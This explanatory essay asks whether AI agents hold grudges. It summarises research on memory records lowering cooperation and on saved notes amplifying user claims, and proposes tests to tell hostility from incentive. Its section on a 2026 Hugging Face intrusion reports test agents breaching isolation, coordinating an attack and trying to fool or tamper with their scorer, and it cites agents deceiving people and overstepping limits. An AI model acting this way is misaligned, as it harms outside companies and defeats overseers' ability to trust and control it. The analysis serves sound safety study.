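Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had seven models play this game and three similar ones for up to 500 rounds against copies of themselves. The agents could see a record of between 0 and 80 past rounds, and they knew another round was almost certain to follow. With no record, they mostly defected. They usually cooperated most when they could see five rounds or fewer. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation then fell as the record grew. In the Prisoner's Dilemma,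 for example, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two rounds and 21% when it could see 80.

A long record might reduce cooperation because of its length or its contents. To test this, Liu and colleagues kept the record at 80 rounds in one of the games but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which everyone had cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. When behaviour changes after an edit to the record alone, with the same model and request, that is a sign that the cause is in memory.

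Liu and colleagues call agents with an 80-round record "grudge-holders" and agents with a two-round record "forgivers". When they paired one of each, the agent with the longer record cooperated less, by 28 percentage points in the case of Llama 4 Scout. Their analysis of the agents' written reasoning suggests a cause other than a grudge. Agents with a long record wrote less about what both partners could gain by cooperating, and words such as "trust" and "sustain" became rarer, by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B. Words of suspicion, such as "betray" and "risk", were about as frequent with a long record as with a short one.

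A training experiment supports this. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Mistral 7B, on reasoning from one game that looked ahead to long-term benefits. In a different game, with 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 35% to 100%. This result is confounded because 98% of the reasoning it was trained on ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned to cooperate as well as to look ahead. Some models also mentioned past defections in up to about 90% of their reasoning and still cooperated, so remembering an offence doesn't always lead a model to retaliate.

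Two further changes would show whether any of these agents holds a grudge. Liu and colleagues' replacement records altered both players' past moves, so an agent that cooperated again may have been following its own example rather than forgiving its partner. Testers could instead replace only the partner's moves. They could also leave the record unchanged and tell the agent that a newcomer has taken the partner's place. If the agent treated the newcomer just as badly, its pessimism would be about the game, but if it treated the newcomer better, its attitude would be directed at the old partner. Even then, "distrust" might fit better than "hostility", since defecting protects an agent against a partner who defects.

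The present evidence suggests that the attitude belongs to an agent together with the record it can see, and that it is something like a loss of hope in cooperation. It is unclear what the attitude is directed at, and it lasts as long as the agent can still see the bad rounds.

Saved notes can carry such a state into a new conversation, and they can be wrong. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested personal agents built on sixteen models on 1,600 tasks. In each task, a user made a claim in one chat and then started a second, connected to the first only by any note the agent had chosen to write. Agents relied on the claim in their later answers 68.1% of the time when they had saved it, and 35.6% when they hadn't. In 38.8% of runs, the note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it.

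The comparison between saved and unsaved claims is not quite fair, because agents may have saved the claims they were more inclined to believe. But when Mao and colleagues firmly told the agents not to save such claims, failures dropped to the level of runs with no note, which suggests that the notes themselves caused most of the added failures. Editing a note helped less, reducing failures from 36.3% to 30.3% in one of the two agent systems and by about as much in the other.

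The same thing could happen with an opinion about a person. Suppose Eva remarks on Monday that Ana's code is a bit careless. The agent writes down that Ana's code is unreliable, and on Thursday it treats Ana as someone whose work should be rejected. To Ana, this would look like a grudge, though she had never offended the agent and it had never formed its own view of her. A company that suspected this could swap the notes on two customers. If the bad treatment followed the notes to the other customer, the notes would be the cause. If it stayed with the first customer, her own messages would be a more likely cause.

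### The Hugging Face intrusion

Accounts of the most harmful of these cases have not emphasised any hostile words. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026) and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, investigated. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how an automated program was scoring their work.

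If that is right, Hugging Face was harmed without being hated, like the ants under Yudkowsky's concrete. The agents wanted to know how the scoring worked, and the company was a place where they might find out. The attack grew out of efforts to fool or tamper with the scorer. Those efforts would also have deceived OpenAI, but the same motive explains that without any ill will toward OpenAI.

Testers can tell hostility from harm done for an incentive by removing or moving the incentive and seeing whether the harm follows. They could repeat the exercise in a sealed imitation of the internet and give the agents a description of the scorer. Agents with nothing against Hugging Face should then leave it alone. In another version, a different company could hold the information, and those agents should attack that company instead. An agent that was hostile to Hugging Face would keep attacking it in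 both versions, even though this would interfere with its own task.

According to Redwood Research, some of the real agents put their own tasks at risk by taking part in experiments meant to produce information for the others. This was a kind of self-sacrifice to help other agents, and there is no sign that any of them did it to hurt the company.

The investigators inferred the motive largely from what the agents wrote, and the 700 agents may not all have had the same one. The inference is more credible than a chatbot's answer to a question about its feelings, because the agents were writing to coordinate work and their actions matched their messages. It also fits a June 2026 progress report from before the intrusion, in which METR (2026) found that agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the tasks or appear to complete them. METR knew of no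 case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had done anything egregious to gain lasting power.

In this case, a group of agents, each with its own thread, wanted information about a score, and that want may not have lasted beyond the test. The company still suffered a serious intrusion, and its security staff would have had the same work to do if the agents had hated the company.

### When two causes work together

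Removing one cause at a time can mislead testers when the hostility depends on two causes together. In an invented example, Ana's coding agent runs on a fine-tuned model and keeps notes on her, and testers count its harsh replies to 100 of her requests under four conditions.

| | With its notes on Ana | Without the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned weights | 40 | 8 |
| Original weights | 6 | 4 |

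Deleting the notes removes 32 of the 40 harsh replies, and restoring the weights from before fine-tuning removes 34. Someone who tried only one of these changes would blame whichever cause it removed. The two effects add up to 66, more than the total, so the replies cannot be divided between the two causes. Neither cause produces many harsh replies without the other. Perhaps the fine-tuning made the model likely to be hostile to people with a history of complaints, and the notes supplied that history.

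In that case, the agent as a whole, including both its weights and its notes, would hold the attitude, and the company could end the hostility by changing either. To find out whether the hostility was directed at Ana in particular, the testers could copy her notes into Eva's file and change only the name. If Eva also received about 40 harsh replies, the agent would be hostile to anyone with those notes.
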